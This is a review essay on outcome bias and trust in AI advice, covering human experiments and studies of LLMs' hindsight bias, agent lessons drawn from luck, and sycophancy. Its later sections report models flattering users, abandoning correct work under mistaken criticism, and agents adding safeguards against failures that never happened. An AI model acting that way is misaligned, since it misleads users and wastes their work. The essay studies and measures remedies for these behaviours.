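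The effect on confidence is more troubling for anyone who cares about process. People with the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, nearly 12 points more than the 65.3% for those without it. Their accuracy across all questions was only about 5 points higher, since the chatbot was wrong half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

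In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. People then rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% without the payments and feedback, but they still accepted most of the errors.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), a program for managers at the researchers' university, repeats their argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments used seven trick questions, which can't establish that. The researchers also didn't give people a full later test without the chatbot, so the experiments don't show that people reason worse afterwards.

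The lung-scan trainees, by contrast, often rejected the AI's mistakes. While they had the AI, they disagreed with it in 13.8% of the cases where it was right and 75.6% of the cases where it was wrong. They had been warned that it made mistakes, and they could look at the scan themselves. People who consult a chatbot about a puzzle often have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

### Saying "I don't know"

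A good decision process includes noticing when there is too little information to support any answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, choosing details that the AI model would nearly always get wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first four experiments, those with the AI could ask for its advice, and in the last the advice appeared automatically.

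| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. If a person has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

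0.10 × p − 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.20 × p − 0.10

which is positive only when *p* is above a half. In Study 2, people with the AI and money at stake were right only 17% of the time and hardly ever declined, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. They would have done better to decline every time.

People using the AI did not realize how often they were wrong. In the version of Study 2 without money, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so they had a fair idea of how little they knew. With the AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%.

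The film questions were designed to trip people up, and someone who has found chatbots helpful with facts has reason to expect a correct answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that some stronger models often got most of these questions right. The more general result is that people treated having an answer as a reason to give one. Like Shaw and Nave, the researchers tested people only while the AI was available. If the habit persisted without the AI, it would affect more than trivia, since a manager who always gets a fluent recommendation may stop asking whether anyone knows enough to make one.

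### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is the task closest to judging odds in ordinary life, and in 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that people made more accurate forecasts when they could consult an LLM assistant. Because this result measures people and the assistant working together, it doesn't show whether those people would forecast better or worse than before once they lost the assistant. The Good Judgment Project's training improved people's own forecasts, so it is the standard for an assistant that is meant to teach.

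An unaided test of forecasters takes more work than one on fractions, because forecasts, like poker hands, have to be scored in large numbers. Suppose an assistant teaches someone who used to say 90% about events that happen 75% of the time to say 75%. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.42 to 0.375, or by about 11%, which is close to the best gains from the project's training. But on each event that does happen, the old 90% would have scored better by 0.105, and on each one that doesn't, worse by 0.495. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.26, so the number of questions needed to tell the two habits apart with the usual 95% confidence is

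n = (1.96 × 0.26 / 0.045)² ≈ 128

Even then, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Recruiting more people would be of limited help, because they would all be forecasting the same events and the same chance outcomes would affect all their scores. The researchers would also have to wait for the events to happen and keep participants from using AI in the meantime.

Studies that use medical images don't have to wait for outcomes, because the correct diagnoses are already known. He and colleagues asked trainees how sure they were of each diagnosis. On the last 15 scans, the average gap between a trainee's confidence and accuracy was 6.6 points for those who had used the AI on the first 15, compared with 9.3 for those who had worked alone. Trainees who had only watched worked examples showing the AI's probabilities had a gap of 9.6, no better than the control group,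 even though their diagnoses had improved. In the blood-cell experiment, too, most displays of an AI's judgement left people as overconfident as before.

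## When is deferring to an AI a sound way to decide?

If an AI is right more often than the person using it, following its advice is the better decision process, even when a particular answer turns out to be wrong. The people who copied a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments may not have stopped thinking, since they didn't know the researchers had made the chatbot wrong half the time.

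Even simple formulas can make better predictions than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with people at predicting human health and behaviour. The formulas did better by 10% on average. The human experts did better in only eight of the 136 studies, according to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024).

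### When the two disagree

Suppose an AI is right on 85% of questions and a person on 70%. Each question has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. Out of every 100 questions, on average:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| AI wrong | 10.5 | 4.5 |

They disagree on 36 questions, and the share of these on which the AI is right is

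25.5 / (25.5 + 10.5) ≈ 71%

Someone who always sides with the AI will be right 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for someone who sides with it in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements. The second approach is less accurate because it discards good advice, though it may feel like a sensible compromise.

The person's own opinion is still useful, even if she always follows the AI. When the two agree, the answer is right 93% of the time. When they disagree, she knows to be less sure, because 70% of the AI's mistakes (10.5 out of 15) occur in these cases, and she can order another test or ask a colleague. She loses this warning if she reads the AI's answer first and lets it shape her own.

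### Knowing something the AI does not

The 71% is an average, and a person may have good reason to think that a particular case is different. Suppose an AI predicts that a student will pass a course, and such predictions are right 85% of the time, or odds of 17 to 3. The teacher knows that the student has just stopped coming to class, but the AI does not. If that is ten times as common among students who fail as among those who pass, the odds become 17 to 30. The student then has a 36% chance of passing, so the teacher should overrule the AI.

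If the fact is only twice as common among those who fail, the odds of a pass become 17 to 6. That is still a 74% chance, so the AI's prediction should stand. Overruling it would be justified only if the fact were nearly six times as common among those who fail, and much of what people notice about a case is weaker evidence than that.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers knew more than the AI, which lacked three facts they could see, including how many hours each student studied. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and showed them examples that fitted the claim, but it was right only about 60% of the time on the main task.

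When the AI was wrong, workers who had its advice did worse than those without it. Rastogi and colleagues blamed anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. Collins objects that it is not a bias to trust a figure that the experimenters had supplied and seemed to confirm. Calling the workers' decisions poor because the advice was bad comes close to judging those decisions by their outcomes.

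The researchers also varied how long workers had to decide and whether they saw how confident the AI was. Collins points out that whenever a change made workers less likely to follow wrong advice, it also made them less likely to follow right advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. He also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two did alone, except on creative tasks.

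High average accuracy can also hide a weakness. An AI that is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones will be right 85% of the time if one case in ten is unusual. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow the AI on the ordinary cases and ignore it on the unusual ones, which would make her right 88% of the time. But she has to recognise which cases are unusual. The people who asked an AI about obscure details in films didn't recognise them, and hardly ever declined to answer.

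### Reasons to keep one's own judgement

Recognising the AI's weak spots takes skill, and people who always defer may lose it, as the colonoscopy doctors may have lost some of theirs. Suppose the person's own accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. She will now disagree with the AI on 46.5% of questions, and those questions will include only 55% of its mistakes. Her disagreement used to be a useful sign of where the AI was wrong, but checking the questions they disagree on is now little better than checking questions at random.

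The AI may also be unavailable, for instance during an outage or in an emergency, but this is a weaker reason not to defer to it than it looks. If the AI is missing 5% of the time and the person's unaided accuracy has dropped to 60%, she is still right about 84% of the time overall, far more often than if she had always worked alone. The reason is much stronger if the AI is likely to be missing just when a mistake would do the most harm. She could stay in practice by handling one case in ten without help, which would lower her overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. She could also write down her own answer before she sees the AI's, which takes time but doesn't lower her accuracy.

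Some choices depend on what a person wants, so no general accuracy figure can settle them. A man who needs $200 for Friday's rent may be right to refuse a gamble even if an AI correctly calculates that it is worth more on average. Someone considering a bypass operation can defer to an AI about the 8% risk of death and still decide for himself how much the pain matters. An AI can ask about his priorities and may help him see them more clearly, but if it guesses them wrongly, it can estimate every risk correctly and still recommend the wrong choice.

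The last argument is about groups. If seven people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 87% of the time. With eleven people, the figure is 92%. If they all defer to the same AI, their vote is only as accurate as the AI, at 85%, however many people vote. Second opinions also become less useful, because a second hospital may use the same AI and repeat its mistake. Chess players' openings became more alike as Lichess improved its analysis, so shared advice can make people's choices converge.

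Even people who work alone share some mistakes, because they have similar training and fall for the same tempting answers. The lung-scan trainees who had used an AI were more accurate by majority vote than those who had not. Small groups also gain less from independence. If three independent people are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right only 78% of the time, so they would do better to follow the AI.

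A defender of deference can also reply that some skills are worth losing. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and the rest are hardly worse off. A doctor who stops estimating surgical risks in her head could spend that time talking to patients about what they want. The comparison with square roots has limits, since a calculator is almost never wrong and has no weak spots that its user needs to recognise. Still, if an AI estimates a certain kind of risk reliably, and somebody checks its estimates against results, most of its users may not need to be good at estimating that risk.

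The skill of judging advisers is harder to give up, because someone has to decide whether the AI deserves trust, and anyone who asks a second AI has to decide whether to trust that one too. Experiments suggest that people making this judgement are often swayed by results, including those due to luck.

### Rewarded for luck

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, tested whether people judge a decision differently when an algorithm has made it. One participant, the agent, managed money for another, the principal. The agent could decide how much to invest or leave the choice to an algorithm. Ismagilova gives the details in her doctoral thesis, *Human technology interaction* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the study. She recruited 901 people in Britain.

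The investment gained 250% with probability one-third and otherwise lost everything, so its average return was (1/3) × 250% − (2/3) × 100% ≈ 17%. It was a reasonable bet for someone who cared only about the average, but it failed two times in three. Principals saw how much the agent had invested and whether the algorithm had made the choice. They could then give the agent up to 50 points or deduct up to 50.

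Principals who had to decide before they knew the result gave an average of 20.6 points. Those who already knew it gave about 32 after a success and 11 after a failure. The rewards were not significantly different when an algorithm had made the choice by picking at random from the choices of earlier participants.

There was weak evidence that principals were more lenient with agents who had delegated and then lost large sums, but few of these agents had invested that much. The reward is also an imperfect measure of how principals rated the decision, because someone who has just won money may feel generous. Still, the outcome had a considerable effect on the reward, and delegating the decision to an algorithm did not make principals pay more attention to the process.

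### Trust after each result

Ahn and colleagues studied how people's trust in an AI changes from one piece of advice to the next. They asked 1,511 people to estimate the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each estimate alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's. Only some participants learned the outcome after each couple. The AI classified about 79% of couples correctly in testing, and its estimates were usually better than the participants'.

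The researchers measured trust by the *weight of advice*:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A final answer of 90% gives a weight of 1.25, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. A final answer of 30% gives −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI.

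Outcome feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's estimate by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It also made people more extreme in both directions, raising the share of overshooting from 8.5% to 21.3% and the share of contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had moved towards the AI's estimate and ended up further from the truth trusted it less on the next couple, even though the two couples were unrelated and the AI was still the better forecaster on average.

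The gain in accuracy was small, and significant in only one of the two experiments. Accuracy was measured as the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which favours extreme answers. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, saying 100% gives a smaller average error (0.30) than saying 70% (0.42). Overshooting may therefore have been worse judgement than the results suggest.

Some participants also saw bar charts of the factors behind the AI's predictions, but these had no reliable effect on trust. Information about results therefore affected how much people relied on the AI much more than information about its reasons did, although a chart of factors gives only a limited account of reasoning.

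### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after removing the fastest and slowest. Participants all saw the same 24 records, each listing eight results as successes or failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next result being a success. One group thought the records showed an AI model's predictions of share prices, another thought they showed a person's, and the third thought they showed rolls of a die that had to beat a fixed but unknown number.

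When a record had mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of people who counted on another success rose by 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The difference between the AI and the human was statistically significant in one kind of analysis but not in another. After a late run of successes, people reacted similarly to the AI and the human, but they expected the die's successes to end.

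Reacting most strongly to the die would have made more sense. Someone who thinks the number to beat is equally likely to be anything from one to six should expect a success about 70% of the time after six successes in eight, and about 30% after two. But daily share prices are close to unpredictable, so six good guesses in eight are probably mostly luck. People seem to have seen skill in a forecaster's short record, and they treated an AI's record nearly the same as a person's.

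The researchers then told participants how well they had done, having secretly arranged for the most popular guesses to be right for half of the participants and wrong for the rest. Of those who had seen the AI's records, 65% chose the AI again for a final round after the favourable arrangement and 47% after the unfavourable one, although the AI was equally good in both cases. People who had seen the human's records mostly switched to the AI, but they too were more likely to stay with their original choice after the favourable arrangement.

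### Algorithm aversion

People sometimes abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which Dietvorst and colleagues call *algorithm aversion*. In their five studies, people could earn money from forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and had to choose between a formula's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Those who had first seen how the formula's earlier forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it.

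Of the 741 people who saw both the formula and the person forecast, 83% saw the formula do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, seeing only the formula's forecasts lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed after they saw the results, even though they made larger errors than the formula.

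Some loss of confidence in the formula was reasonable for anyone who had expected it to be nearly perfect. A forecast in that study earned money only if it came within five percentile points of the truth, and the formula's forecasts did so less than 20% of the time. But the task was just as hard for people, who should have lost confidence in their own forecasts too.

Later work suggests that people have no general dislike of algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from two decades of experiments and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which varied with the context and often with how researchers studied it. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment.

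Early studies may have found stronger aversion to algorithms because participants had to give up a forecast they had worked on. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) gave people two ready-made forecasts to use in making their own and found very little aversion. Participants did notice a human's better record more readily than an algorithm's. But attachment to one's own work can't explain everything, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same aversion when people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a stranger's.

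In four experiments reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people were put off an algorithm more by errors that even a novice can confidently spot than by equally large errors that were harder to see. People avoided a human who made a blatant mistake in much the same way.

A blatant mistake can be a fair sign that an adviser is weak on a certain kind of case. But if people lose trust in an AI mainly because of the errors they notice, they will trust it too much when its errors are fluently worded and too little when its errors are fewer but obvious.

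### Judging an adviser by its last answer

Suppose a person follows an AI whenever its last answer was right, and otherwise relies on her own judgement. She is right 70% of the time, and the AI's mistakes come at random. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she is right on

0.85 × 85% + 0.15 × 70% ≈ 83%

of questions. She would have done better to follow it throughout, but she drops it after every mistake.

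If the AI is right only 55% of the time, she should ignore it. Instead she follows it after every lucky success, and is right on

0.55 × 55% + 0.45 × 70% ≈ 62%

of questions, which is worse than working alone. The same habit makes her undertrust a good adviser and overtrust a poor one. The overtrust costs her more here, about eight percentage points compared with two.

A slightly longer record is not much more reliable. Over ten questions, a person who is 70% accurate has about a 29% chance of doing at least as well as an AI that is 85% accurate. The gap in their scores averages 0.15 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.581, so by the same calculation as for poker winnings, it takes about 58 questions to have even a 50% chance of showing that the AI is better. The person would also need to record her own answers to the same questions, which few people do before deciding whom to trust.

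## Do AI systems themselves judge decisions by their results?

An AI could judge people's decisions by their results, just as people judge an AI when they drop a good one after a single wrong answer. A chatbot that gave a sound choice a lower rating because it turned out badly would teach outcome bias to anyone who asked it for a review. The tutors for the spider game could not make this mistake, because their program calculated the value of each click before anyone knew what the click would reveal. An LLM doesn't come with such a calculation, and it learns from human writing that includes a great deal of praise for how clever winners were.

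### Blame after an accident

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a pedestrian and the other gets home safely. People often blame the first driver more, partly because the accident makes the risk look greater than it did beforehand. The researchers reran a study of such judgements with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. Each model estimated the risk before it learned how the story ended and again afterwards, when it also rated the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

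In the original study, people gave higher ratings for risk, negligence, blame and punishment when the story ended badly, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, d was between 1.43 and 5.97. Part of the difference arises because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's (an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62), so the same gap in ratings gives a d about 1.8 times as large for a model. Adjusting for this would raise the largest human effect to roughly 1.5, still far below 5.97, so at least some of the models' gaps in ratings were probably wider than people's.

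People judge more fairly when they see both endings of a story side by side, because it is then obvious that only luck differs. GPT-4 did too, and its ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence no longer depended on the ending. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending, but as Baron and Hershey warned, that doesn't necessarily mean a lower opinion of the decision. The gap between endings shrank but stayed large in Claude 2.1's ratings of recklessness and negligence, and it grew in most of Llama 2's ratings. Gemini Pro gave too few usable answers to support a conclusion.

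Those models are about three years old. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer ones in October and November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Such an item might describe a man who leaves his bicycle unlocked and ask how likely a thief is to take it. The models first estimated the odds without knowing what happened. In separate sessions, they learned the outcome and estimated how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone.

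When Jhang told these three models to set the outcome aside, their estimates were on average slightly lower than those they had made without knowing it, the opposite of hindsight bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without that instruction. The instruction may have made the models overcorrect, but Jhang mentions other possible reasons for the low estimates, such as the wording of the question or the items being public.

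The format of the question also mattered. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its higher reasoning setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one moved its answers about 4.5 points in the direction of hindsight bias. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models read patients' medical timelines. The newer models' good results on short questions about odds therefore don't guarantee that they would review a long, messy case fairly.

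### A lesson drawn from bad luck

A reviewer also has to say what to do next time. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether luck gets into that advice. The subjects were LLMs acting as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Many agents write lessons after a task and read them before the next one, much as a poker player might keep notes. The experiment had four steps:

1. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that cost the same. A log showed that one tool was more reliable. In a sample task, one had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145.
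2. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool and the run failed because of a passing error. In other versions the run succeeded, or the agent chose the worse tool.
3. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.
4. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one note, which was either the lesson or something irrelevant. It then chose a tool for the next run.

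In the sample task, one failure deserves almost no weight because it lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers on 9 October 2026, under a plan Nakayashiki had published beforehand. When models read a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note, and also 0.4% when they read a lesson from a successful run.

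The models varied widely around the average. Six let the luck influence their later choices: Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna chose it occasionally, but too seldom to meet the plan's test.

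Some of the lessons show how the mistake happens. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool immediately after a failure. That is sensible advice for rescuing a failed run, but the agent in the next session applied it to the first choice of a new run. Grok 4.7 gave the long record little weight in one lesson, writing, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in another task that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and that agents should keep choosing the more reliable tool.

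Nakayashiki also gave the models a note that ordered them to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Kimi K3 obeyed it in none of 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 in four. But both chose the worse tool more than 10% of the time after reading the lessons they had drawn from a failure. A wrong conclusion may be more persuasive when it comes with an explanation, and people want explanations from a tutor.

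### When switching is a mistake

Part of the effect may be reasonable caution. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In those tasks, the lesson raised the share of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points, after allowing for how the models reacted to the result without a lesson, compared with 18.1 points in the other tasks. Only the 4.2-point increase is clearly due to error, because in the other tasks an agent might reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

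Even so, the lesson contained no new evidence, because the model reading it already had the log and the last result. But the model was told only that the notes came from earlier runs, so it may have treated them as reflecting wider experience. The failure also appeared twice, as the last result and in the lesson, and Nakayashiki did not test repeating the failure without giving advice. When the same lesson accompanied a report of success, models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

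Lucky successes had no detectable effect on the models' choices. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. People misjudge both lucky successes and unlucky failures, as the principals in Ismagilova and Ploner's experiment did. But the models had a long log of evidence against the worse tool. Someone reviewing a choice of career or business partner has no such log, so this result doesn't show that a chatbot would recognize a lucky success in those cases.

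### Changing the instructions

ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, it tells the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which presupposes that the decision was flawed. In a 2026 study that Nakayashiki cites, Su Wang and colleagues found that AI systems for improving agents sometimes added safeguards against failures that had never happened, in part because their instructions presupposed failures.

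Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound. This lowered the share of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second gave the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change, which lowered the share to 3.1%.

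| Worse tool chosen after a chance failure | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with the note on judging the decision | Lesson under the neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
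| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The note is similar to the instruction that failed to stop Baron and Hershey's students from judging decisions by their results. It helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Neither the note nor the neutral instruction helped Mistral Large 4 much. The neutral instruction both used even-handed wording and gave them permission to leave things alone, so the results don't show which change the models needed.

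Both remedies also need to be tested with tools that have really broken. Every failure in the experiment was a temporary error, so ignoring it was always right. A model that had learned to ignore single failures might keep using a broken tool. A tutor has to be able to tell whether a surgeon's bad results come from bad luck or declining skill.

### Where the biases come from

Outcome bias is one of many human biases that researchers have looked for in LLMs. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (*The Bias is in the Details*, 2025) analysed 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, and found that 17.8% to 57.3% of answers fitted one of eight biases.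 The eight did not include outcome bias or hindsight bias.

Such percentages depend on what the researchers count as bias. In one illustration, Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to take 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average. But the safe choice may suit someone who can't afford to lose, like the man who needs his rent by Friday.

They found that more detailed prompts made models less prone to most of the biases, by up to 14.9%. But overattribution, the habit of explaining what people do by their character instead of their circumstances, became up to 8.8% more common. This habit is closely related to blaming someone for bad luck, so a user can't rely on a more detailed prompt to get a fairer judgment.

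Copying human behaviour is one likely source of these biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred one of two imaginary currencies of equal value. The models then favoured that currency too, though less strongly when the preference cost them more. They showed a similar tendency when the reported behaviour revealed no preference, such as people choosing 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other.

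In another study, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then decided whether to accept a series of coin tosses. The models showed more loss aversion when the research reported stronger loss aversion, even though the text described it as a bias. One weakness of this finding is that the researchers told the models to answer using only the information in the summary, which a model might take as a request to predict what the people in the research would do.

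If copying of this kind extends to outcome bias, a model could describe Baron and Hershey's findings accurately and still rate the physician lower when the operation fails. Copying would also make the heart operation case a poor test for a chatbot, since its training data probably include both the case and the expected answer.

Training a model to follow instructions may increase outcome bias. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviews a study by Itzhak and colleagues in which models with this training showed three biases more strongly than models without it. But those models are now old, and outcome bias was not one of the three.

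### When the user is pleased, or sorry

People who ask a chatbot to review a decision usually mention how it turned out, and often how they feel about it. LLMs tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A chatbot might therefore praise a reckless investment because the user is delighted with the profit, even if it would have judged the same investment correctly from a neutral description. A direct test would keep the decision and the result the same and change only the feelings the user expresses.

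*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes something similar with moral conflicts instead of gambles. The study changed how narrators described their own part in a conflict and recorded whom the models blamed. The models blamed narrators more when the narrators criticised themselves, while self-justification made the models sceptical and backfired. The paper acknowledges that some of the added language might be real evidence, since a narrator who admits to a pattern of bad behaviour has supplied a new fact.

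That is not simple flattery, but it could still produce outcome bias. A woman whose sensible investment has lost money is likely to describe it with regret. If the chatbot treats her regret as an honest admission of fault, it will agree that she chose badly, and the loss will have influenced its judgement through her tone. It is harder to guess whether the chatbot would be as sceptical of a cheerful account of a lucky win as of a self-justifying account of a quarrel.

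### Writing the bet down first

Mistaken criticism can also make a model abandon good work. To prevent this, Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, borrows advice from Annie Duke's *Thinking in Bets* to write down what you believe, why, and how sure you are before you see the outcome. Bui has an agent list its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. The agent then checks specific complaints, but if the user complains vaguely about a claim it had rated at least 50% likely, it keeps its work and asks which case failed.

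Bui tested this on five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon, in October 2026. Ordinarily, a bare complaint lowered the agents' confidence by the same amount whether their work was right or wrong. After mistaken criticism of correct code, 3.5 Flash-Lite broke the code in 28.4% of cases and 4.0 Argon in 8.9%. With the written record, both figures fell to zero. On hard academic questions, Flash-Lite's rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 70.2% to 14.9%, while Argon's fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.2%.

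An agent could avoid such reversals by ignoring every complaint, so Bui also counted how often agents fixed real mistakes after valid criticism, and combined the two:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − rate of false reversals) + rate of successful corrections) / 2

An agent that never changes its answer scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. One that always gives in fixes every real mistake but also scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Telling agents to be more stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject valid hints. The written record let them keep the claims they had checked and still accept corrections to the others.

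Agents that wrote the same record after reading the complaint recovered very little of the benefit, which fits the evidence on hindsight bias in people. But a complaint is only a stand-in for an outcome. Bui's agents were also defending their own work, whereas a chatbot reviewing a user's decision is usually told about it after the result is known and has no earlier assessment to consult.

A model can still judge a decision by its process if the software hides the result from it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) proposes a method that, as Bui describes it, has a fresh copy of the model evaluate a decision before seeing the context that might bias it. Withholding the result is more reliable in principle than telling a model to ignore it, because a model can't be swayed by something it hasn't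 seen. It is harder to remove the result's influence on the user's own account. A man whose investment failed may leave out the reasons it had looked good, and a copy of the model that never learns of the loss will still judge his decision without them.

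## How could a tutor for this skill be built and tested?

No published trial seems to have measured people's outcome bias before they worked with an AI and again afterwards without it. The closest is an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, described in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) by BIT, a behavioural science consultancy.

Participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers who took the express route arrived late, compared with 11% of those who took a route through an industrial area. Participants took the industrial route, then learned either that the passenger had caught the flight or that a truck had held them up and the passenger had missed it. Either way, the industrial route was the better choice for the next trip.

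One group had no AI. The others could use a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, under different conditions.

| Group | Finished the experiment | Extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 32 points |
| Chatbot available on request | 83% | 26 points |
| Had to message the chatbot before answering | 70% | 10 points |
| Same, but the chatbot asked questions and withheld answers | 65% | 25 points |

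Only the fall to 10 points was statistically significant. Very different numbers of people also dropped out of each group, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could substantially shrink or even reverse the result.

BIT then removed the chatbot and gave everyone new problems about two other biases. People who had used the chatbot did no better than people who hadn't. The experiment shows that people took good advice about the taxi, but BIT did not retest outcome bias, so it doesn't show whether they learned from the advice.

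The chatbot that withheld answers was the closest to a tutor, and it hardly helped. Its instructions suggested open-ended questions such as "What would a successful outcome look like?", which does little to steer people away from outcomes. A tutor would probably do better to ask about the 11% and the 15%.

### Writing the decision down

A tutor could start from a decision journal, in which people record their options, the probability of each result, and their reasons before they know how a choice turns out. Without this record, they would have to rely on memory when looking back, and hindsight bias distorts memory. The recorded probabilities also let the software score a learner's calibration once enough results have come in.

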